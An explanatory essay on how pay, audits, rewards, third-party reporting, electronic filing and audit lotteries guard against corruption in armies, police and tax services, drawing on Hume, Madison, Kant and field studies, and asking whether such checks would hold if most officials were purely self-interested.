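# Safeguards against corruption in the army, police and tax service, and how they fare when most agents are self-interested

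## What corruption is and what safeguards assume about people

Corruption is the use of entrusted authority for private gain, against the rules of the office. The army, the police and the tax service offer unusual opportunities for it because their members have powers that other citizens lack. Soldiers have weapons, police officers can arrest people, and tax officials can demand money and decide how much. States try to prevent corruption with safeguards such as pay that makes the job worth keeping, audits, inspectors, divided powers, locks on armouries and civilian command over soldiers. Social norms also prevent some corruption, though how much is an old dispute. How well the safeguards would work among people without such norms depends on the answer.

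### The definition and its edges

Most writers use some version of the definition above, but every version leaves things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives several counterexamples. A boxer who takes money to throw a fight is corrupt but holds no public office. A police officer who fabricates evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice corrupts his office even though he gains nothing by it. The law is also an unreliable guide, because American companies could legally bribe foreign officials to win contracts until 1977. Scale matters too, since one free hamburger for a police officer usually corrupts nobody, but a steady supply to many officers might if the restaurant owner meant to get round-the-clock police protection and got it.

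An officer who frames a suspect without seeking personal gain falls outside the definition of corruption needed here. Safeguards that work by making misconduct unprofitable have less effect on him, so they can't prevent all misconduct.

The Convention against Corruption (United Nations, 2003) has separate articles on offences such as bribery, embezzlement, trading in influence and abuse of functions, but it does not define corruption. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's page *What is corruption* attributes the lack of a definition to the different forms corruption takes in different places. Member states must criminalise some of these acts and consider criminalising others, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *The UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) in brief*.

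Classical writers, according to Philp's *Corruption* (1998), used the word to mean a collapse of civic virtue that eventually destroys the state. Modern theorists mean the misuse of public office for private gain, so they are concerned with what officials do rather than with the character of citizens.

### Four kinds of corruption

A driver who pays a traffic officer to tear up a speeding ticket is committing bribery. Both the driver and the officer gain, so both have reason to keep quiet and nobody complains.

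In extortion, the official threatens the other party, who loses by paying. For example, a tax inspector tells a shopkeeper that her tax bill will triple unless she pays him now. She doesn't complain because she doesn't trust whoever handles complaints. Extortion can be hard to distinguish from bribery in practice. A driver's payment to a police officer to avoid a speeding fine may look like a bribe, but it is extortion if the driver was never speeding.

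An official can embezzle without a second party. An army paymaster keeps deserters on the payroll and pockets their wages, or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a commissioner of taxation moves public money into his own bank account. No victim is dealing with the official and able to complain, but the records don't match the facts, and someone who counts the soldiers can find the discrepancy.

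The most serious kind of corruption is the seizure of power, in which officers use the army's weapons to replace the government. The private gain is the power itself, with whatever money follows. Police and tax officials can commit smaller versions of it, as when a police chief arrests opposition legislators on the eve of a vote, or a tax director audits only the government's rivals. The UN convention has no article on coups, and a criminal offence would be of limited use because a colonel who captures the government can appoint the judges, so he has less to fear from the courts than someone who steals from the treasury. Unlike the thief, however, he needs many people to go along with him.

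### Principals, agents and collusion

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent knows more about how the task was done. When a finance ministry (the principal) sends an inspector (the agent) to look at a shop's accounts, the ministry sees only his report. If the report shows a low tax bill, the ministry can't tell whether the shop had a poor year, the inspector was lazy, or the shopkeeper bribed him. This problem of hidden information exists even when the rules are excellent and everyone knows them.

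The ministry can hire a second agent to check the first, but the second also knows more than the ministry does. Suppose that the shop owes 10,000. The inspector reports 2,000 in return for a bribe of 3,000, which leaves the shopkeeper 5,000 better off. An auditor finds out. The ministry pays auditors a bonus of 500 for exposing fraud, so the inspector offers him 1,000 to say nothing. The shopkeeper, the inspector and the auditor all do better than under the rules, and the ministry loses 8,000 without knowing it. A secret agreement between people who are meant to check one another is called collusion. Hiring a third person to watch the auditor costs another salary and adds another person who may be worth bribing.

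The ministry's procedures are the same for every auditor, so what happens next depends on this auditor's motives. A self-interested agent follows a rule only when breaking it would leave him worse off. If the auditor is one, he compares 1,000 with 500, considers his chances of being caught, and probably takes the money. If he is an intrinsic norm-follower, he keeps the rule and helps enforce it on others even when nobody is watching him or paying him for it, so he reports them both.

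An outsider also can't easily tell from people's conduct which sort they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes firms that compete for government contracts where bribes are normal. A firm that doesn't pay gets no serious consideration, so firms that would rather not bribe do it anyway. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, because everyone might prefer to stop but a firm that stops alone loses the contract. Widespread bribery is therefore weak evidence that a country is full of knaves. Similarly, an official who has never stolen may never have had a safe opportunity.

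### Measuring something that people hide

All measures of corruption are indirect, for the same reason that the ministry lacks information. The best known is Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), the 31st edition. Transparency International, a campaigning organisation, combined 13 sources to score perceived public-sector corruption in 182 countries, from 0 for highly corrupt to 100 for very clean. The average fell for the first time in more than a decade, to 42, and 122 countries scored under 50. Denmark came top with 89, and South Sudan and Somalia shared last place with 9, according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*.

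The index measures perceived corruption, so a country may look worse when its government starts prosecuting corrupt police and newspapers report the cases, and may look better if the government censors the newspapers. The index also gives each country a single number, which hides differences between the army, police and tax service.

A country with an honest tax office and a crooked police force gets a single score for both, so the score doesn't show how the services differ.

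Surveys of bribe payers measure experience more directly. Interviewers ask households or firms whether they paid an official in the past year, which one, and how much, so researchers can distinguish bribes paid to the police from those paid to the tax office. But payers have to admit to the bribe, and those who benefited most from it have the most reason to deny it, so these surveys probably detect extortion better than bribery. They detect almost no embezzlement, because ordinary people don't witness it. They also miss people who avoid the police because they expect to be extorted, since those people have no bribes to report.

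Auditors check records against what they describe, such as an invoice against the road that was built or a payroll against the soldiers on parade. Audits are the best way to find embezzlement, but they work poorly for bribes paid to avoid a traffic ticket, which leave no record to check. The number of irregularities found also rises when auditors look harder, and careless bookkeeping can be mistaken for theft. If an auditor has been bribed to give a corrupt office a clean report, that report looks the same as one on an honest office.

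None of these methods covers seizures of power. An army that has attempted no coup in fifty years may be loyal, deterred, or waiting for a chance. Low figures for the other kinds of corruption are similarly ambiguous, because the measures can't show whether officials are honest or just effectively monitored.

### Knaves, angels and devils

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume adopted a maxim from earlier political writers that whoever designs a government should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. The designer should then arrange things so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Without such an arrangement, people have only their rulers' goodwill to rely on, which on this view gives them no protection.

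Hume did not believe that most men were knaves, and he found it strange that the maxim of treating every man as one could be true in politics but false in fact. He argued that groups weaken the restraint of honour. A man on his own cares what others think of him, but a member of a party can count on its approval for whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else. Majority voting makes this worse, because once the majority follows its own interest, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest member. Hume was writing about parliaments, but his argument also fits a squad of police officers who share their takings.

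Hume's own test case relies partly on honest people, even though his maxim is to design for knaves. The House of Commons controlled the money and could have stripped the crown of its powers one by one. He thought Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that it must, since men never have enough power. It had not done so, and Hume's explanation was that individual members stood to lose. The crown had offices to hand out, and members who wanted them had reason to protect its powers. His opponents called this patronage corruption. Hume replied that they could call it what they liked, but the constitution needed some of it, though he did not extend this defense to private bribes. He added that patronage was assisted by "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

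James Madison started from a similar assumption in *Federalist No. 51*, one of the newspaper essays of 1787–88 that urged Americans to adopt their new constitution. He argued that people need government because they are not angels, and that government needs controls because the people who run it are not angels either. Its designer therefore has to enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Madison counted elections as the main control and called the rest "auxiliary precautions". Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members or setting their pay, and its own members should have the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment, so that the ambition of one branch's members checks that of another's.

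Madison thought that the same policy already applied in the lower offices of government, where each office checks another and officials' private interests help protect public rights. His argument therefore covers the inspector and the auditor, but it depends on their interests remaining opposed. The auditor who takes 1,000 is also following his interest. Madison's answer for society at large was that a big republic has so many interests and sects that an unjust majority will seldom form. A tax office with one inspector and one auditor has too few people for that answer to apply.

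Immanuel Kant went further in the 1790s, arguing that even a race of devils could set up a state, provided that they were intelligent. Each devil needs general laws for his own survival but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The task is to find a constitution under which their hostile dispositions hold one another in check, so that in public they behave as if they had no such dispositions. Kant thought that a solution must exist because the problem is how to set opposing interests against each other, which doesn't require anyone to become morally better. He pointed to existing states, whose outward conduct already came fairly near to what justice requires, though morality was not the cause. He even reversed the usual order, arguing that good morals come from a good constitution and that one shouldn't wait for them to produce it.

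Kant's claim is stronger than Hume's. A country of mostly decent people can design its institutions for knaves as a precaution and never learn whether the design would work on knaves alone. Kant said that a design could, but he didn't supply one.

### The opposite view, and Byrnes's question

The other tradition holds that institutions work because most people are honest, and that safeguards only have to deal with the rest. Madison himself gave one of its better statements in a speech on June 20, 1788, a few months after *Federalist No. 51*. He called it "a chimerical idea" that theoretical checks or any form of government could make a people secure without virtue. The two texts can be reconciled, since he placed the necessary virtue in the voters and expected them to choose good rulers. But voters don't choose paymasters or constables, so these services need either honest appointments at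 each of many levels between the rulers and the agents, or recruits who are already honest.

The most direct recent version of the question comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025). He wanted to know whether people's experience of human institutions is any guide to how future AI systems would behave, so he first asked why well-run, high-trust societies are stable. One possibility is that well-designed checks and balances can withstand defectors. The other is that the institutions are merely good enough, and the societies are stable because almost everyone follows social norms, and enforces them on others, for its own sake.

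Byrnes rejects the design answer in favor of the norms answer. He thinks that if up to about 99% of people take pride in a norm and will spend their own resources on punishing those who break it, it is hard but feasible to reach a state in which 99% of police officers, judges, soldiers with access to weapons and tax agents are not corrupt and can find and remove the rest. He doesn't count among the 99% anyone who follows the rules only while it benefits them and is always looking for a way around them. The figure is his own estimate, and he cites no data for it.

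In a well-run country in ordinary times, we would expect mostly honest service with a few scandals, whether honesty depends mainly on the design of safeguards or on officials' norms. The two explanations make different predictions when few officials follow those norms. If design matters most, a tax office staffed entirely by self-interested agents should still collect the taxes, given the right pay and audits, whereas if norms matter most, the staff would soon divide the money among themselves despite those safeguards.

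## Pay, detection and dismissal

Self-interested officials might still do their jobs honestly if they stood to lose more from a bribe than they could gain. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that the state pay police officers, auditors and other enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, and dismiss any who turn out to be corrupt. An official who is dismissed then loses the extra pay.

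### How much extra pay an official needs

Suppose that a tax inspector earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. A shopkeeper offers him a bribe b. If he refuses, he has w. If he accepts, there is a chance p, the detection probability, that someone discovers the bribe and punishes him for it. He then loses both the bribe and the job, earns v elsewhere and pays a fine F. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out, and he has the wage and the bribe. An inspector who cares only about his average income refuses if

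w ≥ p(v − F) + (1 − p)(w + b)

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves pw on the left, and dividing by p then gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p − F

The left-hand side is the wage premium, the part of his pay he could not earn elsewhere. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) derives the same condition without the fine.

With a bribe of 1,000 and no fine, the premium has to be at least 1,000 if p is 50%. If p is 5%, it has to be at least 19,000, because the inspector gets away with the bribe nineteen times for every time he is caught. At 1%, it has to be at least 99,000. Poor detection therefore makes it very expensive to prevent bribery through pay. A fine reduces the required premium by its own amount, so a fine of 4,000 would bring 19,000 down to 15,000, but only if the inspector can pay it.

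The premium also depends on what the official could take. A customs officer who can wave through a container of cigarettes needs a much larger premium than a clerk who stamps forms, even if both do equally skilled work.

This calculation doesn't require the inspector to be honest, but p depends on other people to find the bribe, report it and carry out the dismissal. An auditor who takes bribes to stay silent lowers p for every inspector he audits, so the premium that was enough before is now too small.

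### Selling the job

Premiums of this size are expensive, and the taxpayers who fund them get nothing extra if the officials would have been honest anyway. Becker and Stigler proposed making the official pay for his own premium. He pays an entrance fee when he joins, receives the interest on it each year on top of his salary, and gets the fee back as a pension when he retires. If the state dismisses him for corruption, he loses the remaining interest and the pension.

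If the interest rate is 5%, the inspector who must stand to lose 19,000 to stay honest at 5% detection pays 19,000 on joining, earns 950 a year above the market wage, and retires with a pension worth 19,000. Over his career he does no better than in another job, so the state pays nothing extra for his honesty. Dismissal would still cost him 19,000 in any year, including the last, when a salary premium alone would give him little reason to stay honest.

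In theory, the state could then save on audits too. Olken explains that it could cut the probability of detection almost to zero and raise the bond to match, so that a tiny chance of losing an enormous bond would deter everyone at almost no cost. But the state keeps the bond of anyone it dismisses, so large bonds would tempt it to dismiss officials who had done nothing wrong.

Private employers could use the same scheme against theft by their staff, but hardly any do. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, showed that in a simple model a firm should demand large bonds and spend nothing on monitoring. American firms instead spent about 12 billion dollars a year on security, and many checked every expense claim to some degree rather than checking a few and punishing cheats severely. Recruits' lack of cash can't be the whole explanation, because firms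 could still have demanded whatever bond recruits could afford, and they rarely did.

Promising forfeited bonds to a charity would not help much either, because an employer who gained nothing from the forfeit could still threaten a worker with it to make him accept lower pay. A bond therefore removes the need for an honest official only if the employer is honest. Dickens and colleagues doubted that this abuse was the main obstacle for a typical private firm, and put more weight on legal limits to contractual penalties and on the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. The danger of abuse seems greater with a government, which may control the court where a dismissed officer would appeal.

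### When some inspectors are honest

In the models so far, every inspector would take a large enough bribe. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) considered a tax service that recruits both honest and dishonest inspectors and can't tell them apart. The government chooses between three wages to raise the most revenue after paying its staff. What they call an efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery. The ordinary market wage attracts both types and leaves the dishonest free to take bribes. What they call a capitulation wage is below the market wage, so only people who expect to live on bribes apply.

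An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the share of inspectors who are honest. Each inspector could earn 2,000 elsewhere. A dishonest inspector takes 1,000 to let a taxpayer off entirely, and the government catches a quarter of these deals, recovers the tax and replaces the inspector. By the formula above, the wage that deters bribery is 5,000. The capitulation wage is 1,000, since a dishonest inspector makes up the difference in bribes. The table shows what the government keeps per inspector for two amounts of tax due.

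| Tax due | Wage paid | 90% honest | 60% honest | 20% honest | None honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 (deters bribery) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (ordinary) | 7,250 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (capitulation) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 (deters bribery) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 (ordinary) | 2,625 | 1,500 | 0 | −750 |
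| 5,000 | 1,000 (capitulation) | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The percentages describe the people who would apply at the ordinary wage. When nearly all of them are honest, the ordinary wage is best whether 10,000 or 5,000 is at stake, because a high wage would mostly go to people who would be honest anyway. With 10,000 at stake, the high wage becomes best once the honest share falls below 60%. With only 5,000 at stake, the high wage uses up all the tax it protects, and once the honest share falls below about 27%, the government does best to pay a low wage and accept bribery.

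Capitulation also changes who works in the tax office. Honest people won't take a job at half the pay they could get elsewhere, so even a country with many honest people can end up with none in its tax service. *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring* (Wadho, 2012) quotes a Pakistani tax inspector whose superiors expected him to buy his own petrol, paper and postage for official work, at 6,000 rupees a month. "Am I mad to pay it from my pocket?" he asked. In a survey for a Pakistani government task force on tax reform, 73% of respondents called poor pay a major cause of corruption in the service, though people who would benefit from a raise have a reason to say so.

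Besley and McLaren fixed the detection probability in advance and assumed that a dishonest inspector could get a bribe from any household. According to Wadho, the high wage brings in the most revenue under those assumptions when dishonesty is widespread. Wadho changed both assumptions. In his model, a bribe needs a dishonest taxpayer as well as a dishonest inspector, so an inspector in a more dishonest society expects more in bribes and needs a larger premium to refuse them. The government can also lower the premium by spending more on audits. With these changes, high pay becomes less useful as dishonesty spreads, and the government does better to rely on audits where they are cheap and to capitulate where they are expensive.

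The two models give different results when almost everyone is self-interested, which is the case that matters most here. Wadho's assumption about taxpayers seems more realistic for bribery, since an honest shopkeeper won't offer to split the savings on her tax bill. Besley and McLaren's assumption is more realistic for extortion, because an inspector can threaten anyone, honest or not.

### Heavier penalties and rewards

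Raising the penalty looks cheaper than raising either pay or detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) set out the standard argument for ordinary offences in *Public Enforcement of Law*. A fine of 4,000 with a 25% chance of detection costs an offender 1,000 on average, and so does a fine of 10,000 with a 10% chance. The larger fine deters people just as well if they aren't especially afraid of risk, and the state needs fewer inspectors.

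When inspectors are corrupt, a larger fine raises the bribe an offender will pay to avoid it. If an inspector can bargain for 70% of the fine, raising the fine from 4,000 to 10,000 increases his bribe from 2,800 to 7,000. He can also threaten an innocent person with the same fine.

In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) modelled law enforcement on the assumption that people make any corrupt deal that benefits both sides, so nobody is honest on principle. They found that extortion weakens deterrence as well as harming its victims. If offenders expect to lose 1,000 and innocent people expect to lose 200 to corrupt police, breaking the law costs only 800 more than obeying it.

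One remedy is to pay officers a reward for each offence they report, so that an officer who takes a bribe gives up the reward. Suppose that the fine for the offence is 10,000, and that the state detects 10% of bribes and fines the officer and the offender 10,000 each for bribery. Their expected fines for bribery then total 2,000. A reward of 8,000 is just enough to ensure that no bribe leaves them both better off, because the lost reward and the expected fines together equal the 10,000 fine that the offender wants to avoid.

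But the officer can collect the same 8,000 by reporting someone who did nothing. If the state detects 6% of false reports and fines the officer 10,000 for each, framing pays whenever the reward is more than about 638. Often an innocent person will pay the officer not to file the report. No single reward in this example stops both bribery and framing. The best is 638, which prevents framing and extortion but leaves offenders paying bribes of 7,546. When Polinsky and Shavell gave officers less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rose to 9,600. Bribery stopped, but innocent people whom an officer threatened to frame paid him 9,386.

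In the model, the state should punish officers as heavily as it can for bribery and framing, but punishing them for extortion makes things worse. An officer who finds it too risky to take money from an innocent driver instead reports her for an offence she didn't commit and claims the reward. This costs her more than the payment would have.

This surprising result depends on the officer actually being willing to frame her. If he is bluffing, or if fabricating a plausible charge takes effort, a penalty for extortion can help. In the model, the people who detect corrupt officers also don't take bribes themselves. Even with that generous assumption, an entirely self-interested police force remains partly corrupt unless the state can detect framing and bribery cheaply enough to stop both.

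### What happened when governments tried it

Cross-country studies give mixed results on whether higher pay reduces corruption. Of those that Wadho reviews, one on 35 developing countries found no clear sign that competitive salaries improve officials' performance, and another found no significant effect of wages on corruption. A third found an effect in low-income countries, but a government there would have to pay civil servants between two and eight times the manufacturing wage to come close to eliminating corruption by pay alone.

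Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2003) thought such comparisons were likely to miss the effect of wages because they mixed places with very different levels of auditing. Even a well-paid official has nothing to fear if nobody audits, and even a badly paid one behaves if auditors catch everyone, so pay should matter most at intermediate levels of auditing.

They tested this on public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began a crackdown on corruption in September 1996. They compared the prices paid in 544 purchases before and during the crackdown, because a hospital that pays more than others for identical supplies may have a purchasing officer who takes kickbacks. In the estimates that Olken reproduces, prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was strictest. As monitoring eased, prices rose again, to 9.7% below their original level.

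Di Tella and Schargrodsky also estimated what each purchasing officer could have earned elsewhere. During the strict phase, the officers' wage premiums made no clear difference to prices. In the later phase, a 10% larger premium went with a further fall in prices of about 2.5%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is not very strong. The city didn't set the wages at random, and prices can fall because officers become more careful, not only because they become more honest.

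In a trial in Indonesia, published in 2007, Olken varied detection directly. He randomly chose some of the villages that were building roads with public money, raised their chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and told the villagers in advance. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the villages had used. The share of reported road spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages without the extra audits and still 19.2% in villages with them.

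The audits didn't stop theft, so an audit can't be the same as detection in the formula. Bribery of the auditors doesn't fully explain this, because Olken found that their scores agreed to some extent with those of independent engineers. A better explanation is that an audit seldom led to serious punishment. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or unwritten bids, which doesn't prove theft. If only one audit in ten led to punishment, p would be 10% even if the state audited everyone, and the premium would have to be nine times the bribe.

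The audits also moved some of the corruption into hiring. The auditors checked the books and the road but not who got the jobs, and relatives of project heads became more likely to be hired in the audited villages. Olken and Pande (2012) reviewed the wider evidence in *Corruption in Developing Countries* and found that officials do respond to incentives, but that the effects of a policy often fade as officials find other ways to make money.

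In 2010 Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce the bribes that officers collected from truck drivers at roadside stops, but did not improve detection. Records from about 2,100 truck trips, with more than 45,000 occasions for a bribe, allow a comparison with police in neighbouring countries, whose pay did not change, and with other Ghanaian officials on the same roads. After the raise, Ghanaian police put more effort into collecting bribes relative to these other groups, and drivers paid them more in total.

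The formula can explain why the raise failed to reduce bribes, but not why bribes increased. If an officer runs almost no risk of dismissal, doubling his salary barely increases what he can expect to lose by taking bribes, but it shouldn't lead him to demand more either. Perhaps relatives or superiors expected a larger share from officers who were now better off. The comparison can't settle this. It also covers only small bribes on highways, and it doesn't show that a raise combined with real dismissals would have failed.

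Officials who are dismissed can also lose the bribes they hoped to collect later. Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2008), whose work Olken summarises, studied officials who put invented workers on the rolls of an Indian employment programme. When theft from projects that paid by the day became more profitable, the officials stole less from projects that paid by the piece, apparently to protect their jobs so they could steal in future. An official may therefore steal less now to keep a lucrative post, even if all the money he expects from it is illegal.

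Pakistan's Punjab province tried rewards instead of salaries. *Tax Evasion, Corruption, and the Remuneration of Heterogeneous Inspectors* presents a model in which paying inspectors solely with a share of what they collect is optimal if all of them are corruptible, but a mixture of salary and share is better if some are honest. Whether such rewards make honest inspectors less honest is a separate question.

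*Tax farming redux* (2016), by Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken, reports a trial that randomly assigned 482 property tax units in the province to ordinary pay or one of three performance-pay schemes. One scheme rewarded collectors for revenue alone, and the others also took account of taxpayers' satisfaction or the accuracy of assessments. After two years, revenue had grown 46% faster in the units with performance pay than in those with ordinary pay. The revenue-only scheme raised growth the most, by 64%, and taxpayers were not much less satisfied under it.

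Most of the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before but reported paying higher bribes. A collector who earns a share of the tax loses more by agreeing to a low assessment, so he asks for a larger bribe. Owners either paid it or paid the full tax.

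## Tax officials: outside records and audits

Property tax collectors in Punjab could offer lower bills in exchange for bribes because the bill depended on their own valuation. Officials have much less scope to do this when employers and banks have already reported what a taxpayer earned, so many tax services collect those figures. They also take returns electronically so that taxpayers seldom meet officials. Some assign cases to inspectors at random and have one office decide how much is due and another collect it.

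### Following one tax return

Suppose a nurse earns 40,000 at a hospital, 1,000 in bank interest and 9,000 in cash from private patients. The tax rate is 20%, so she owes 10,000. If the tax service has only her word and an inspector's report, the inspector can offer to report that she owes nothing in exchange for a bribe. If the hospital and the bank also report what they paid her, only the 1,800 due on the cash is still in doubt.

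At a 5% detection probability, an inspector needs a wage premium of nineteen times the bribe to stay honest. If he could charge the nurse a bribe equal to all the tax at stake, outside records would cut that premium from 190,000 to 34,200. They also protect her from some extortion, because he can't falsely claim that the hospital paid her 80,000, though he can still falsely claim that she made 30,000 from private patients.

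A bribe could change the result at several points. The first is before she files, when the hospital could report half her wages and pay the rest in cash. That would need the payroll staff to cooperate, but no official.

She then files online, so no clerk at a counter can refuse her forms until she pays him. But a technician with access to the database could lower her recorded wages for a fee, and everyone who handles the case later would rely on his figure.

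A computer compares a nurse's tax return with the hospital's report of her wages and the bank's report of her interest. If she declares both correctly but leaves out her cash income, the computer finds no mismatch. When it does find one, any official who can clear it by hand can demand a bribe to do so.

If the service audits her anyway and picks the inspector at random, she can't have spent years befriending him. But whoever runs the draw could take a bribe to assign her a friendly inspector. Even if the draw is fair, she learns the inspector's name when he writes to her, and she can then offer him a bribe. If he finds 9,000 in unexplained deposits, he could take the bribe and report that they were gifts from her parents. No outside record would contradict him, so this is probably the easiest place to cheat.

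If the official who assesses the nurse's tax reports her income honestly, the bill for 1,800 goes to a collector in another office. A single official who both assessed and collected the tax could take her cash and record that she owed nothing. The collector can't change the bill, but he can accept 300 to mark the debt as uncollectable. An appeals officer could also cancel it. The nurse needs to bribe only one of these people, so each extra official who can lower the bill on his own gives her another chance to avoid the tax.

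### Income that someone else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Audits in Denmark found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. Evasion was low overall because third parties report most income there.

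Danes' reputation for honesty therefore can't fully explain how much tax they pay. Opportunity seems to matter a lot, though people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may also differ from employees in character. The experiment itself relied on auditors who reported what they found.

Value-added tax (VAT) gets businesses to report on one another. Chile charges 19%, and each firm pays it on the difference between its sales and its purchases. Suppose a sawmill sells wood to a carpenter for 1,000 before tax. The sawmill owes 190 on the sale, and the carpenter can take 190 off his own VAT bill if he has a receipt. If they hide the sale, the sawmill saves exactly what the carpenter loses, so together they gain nothing.

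This stops working when a shop sells the finished table to a household. The household can't deduct anything, so it has no use for a receipt. On a price of 5,000 before tax, the shop can charge 5,500 without a receipt instead of 5,950 with one, and both are better off.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) used two experiments with more than 445,000 Chilean firms to test whether the paper trail deters evasion. In the first, the tax authority told over 100,000 randomly chosen firms that they were more likely to face an audit. Payments rose at once, but much less on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers. Auditors can detect a hidden sale more easily when the buyer has a record of it, so if firms had been evading equally on both kinds of sale, payments should have risen more on sales to other firms, which keep such records. The smaller increase suggests that firms were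 already evading less on those sales.

In Pomeranz's second experiment, the tax authority chose a group of firms it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them that they would be audited. Suppliers of the warned firms then paid more VAT, but customers of those firms did not. A firm that expects an audit wants receipts for what it buys, and a supplier who issues a receipt has to declare the sale.

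The paper trail had worked poorly among these firms until the warning, so it wasn't enough on its own. Most Chilean firms kept handwritten books, which officials saw only during an audit. An inspector who found a mismatch between two firms' records could presumably still have taken a bribe to keep quiet. Comparing the records automatically would have removed that opportunity, but neither the Danish nor the Chilean experiment measured bribes.

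### When many people know the books

The hospital in the example could lie about wages only if everyone who knew the true figures kept quiet. Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argued in 2016 that this is why large firms report truthfully. According to a summary of their argument on the economics website VoxDev, a firm can in principle collude with its employees and business partners, but collusion becomes harder to sustain as more of them know about it.

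If each person who knows about the fraud has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the secret has a 95% chance of lasting the year among 5 people, 61% among 50 and less than 1% among 500. These people don't have to be honest, because someone may report the fraud out of a grudge, perhaps after a quarrel with the boss.

But the calculation treats each person's decision as independent of the others'. If all 500 expect to lose their jobs when the firm gets caught, or live in a town where nobody hires informers, they may all stay silent for the same reason.

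The tax service can also pay for information. If it gives a whistleblower 10% of the tax it recovers, a firm evading 100,000 in tax has to make silence worth at least 10,000 to each person who knows. With more than ten such people, buying their silence in cash costs more than the fraud saves. A firm can get around this by letting only the owner and one accountant see the real books. It can also pay its staff well, since an employee who would lose a good job by reporting the fraud may keep quiet without hush money.

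The whistleblower also has to report to someone, and a self-interested tax official who receives the tip can charge the firm up to 100,000 to suppress it. The argument therefore relies less on employees' honesty but still depends on how the tax service handles tips. A bribe between an inspector and a taxpayer is harder to expose, because only those two people may know about it.

Involving many people also did little, on average, to reduce theft in the Indonesian villages Olken studied. Besides the extra audits, he invited villagers to meetings where project officials had to account for the money, and handed out anonymous comment forms. Each villager would have gained only a little from a better road, and so had reason to leave the complaining to others.

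### Filing without meeting an official

In Tajikistan, each tax official handled a fixed group of taxpayers and saw them often. In a 2013 survey, 32% of firms expected to give gifts in meetings with tax officials. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) studies what happened when firms in the capital, Dushanbe, filed their taxes online instead of in person.

Researchers randomly divided firms into three groups, and 1,498 firms took part. One group got training in electronic filing and help with every step of registration, another got only the training, and the third got neither. About a year later, 93% of the firms with full help had filed online at least once, compared with about 60% of the others. Training alone made no clear difference, so the researchers used the effect of the full help to estimate what electronic filing did.

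Electronic filing saved a firm almost five hours a month, about 40% of the time it spent on taxes. It had no clear average effect on taxes or bribes, but the average combined opposite changes in two groups of firms. Among firms that the tax authority scored as more likely than average to be evading, electronic filing roughly doubled tax payments. Among the rest, both tax payments and bribes seem to have fallen.

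Okunogbe and Pouliquen think that officials had been helping the risky companies pay less until electronic filing stopped them. The safer companies may have been paying too much, because officials had revenue targets to meet. But these companies may instead have been paying the right amount because officials were watching them, and begun to evade once electronic filing removed that oversight. The estimates for the two groups are also imprecise, especially after a correction for testing many outcomes at once.

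Companies could go back to filing on paper, and those with the most to hide did so more often. Even with full help, 22% of the riskier companies stopped filing online within six months, compared with 9% of the safer ones. The gain in tax faded as they left. Compulsory online filing would prevent companies from returning to paper, although firms in Dushanbe still had to visit the tax office every quarter to confirm their payments.

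Okunogbe told the World Bank (2022) that even if a government knows exactly who owes what, information and notices won't keep people paying without credible enforcement.

### Choosing whom to audit by lottery

Some income, such as a nurse's cash fees or a shop's sale of a table, leaves no outside record, so the tax service has to look for it through audits. An official who chooses whom to audit can sell exemptions from audit or threaten people who have done nothing wrong. Choosing by lottery prevents both abuses, provided that the official can't rig the draw.

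In 2003, Brazil's federal government began using public lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the lotteries chose at random, they could measure the effect of a past audit, which reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. According to their model, most of the reduction came from a greater fear of consequences such as prosecution, and less from fear of the voters.

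The audits in Olken's trial had a larger effect, cutting missing road spending by nearly a third. The two results measure different things, but there is also reason to expect a difference, because Olken's villagers knew that auditors were coming, whereas a Brazilian mayor whose town had already been audited faced only a small chance of another audit.

Both studies examined local spending, but a tax service could use the same method on its own inspectors by having a second inspector redo a random sample of closed cases. This would expose the story about the nurse's parents if the second inspector checked the case properly and didn't take a bribe himself.

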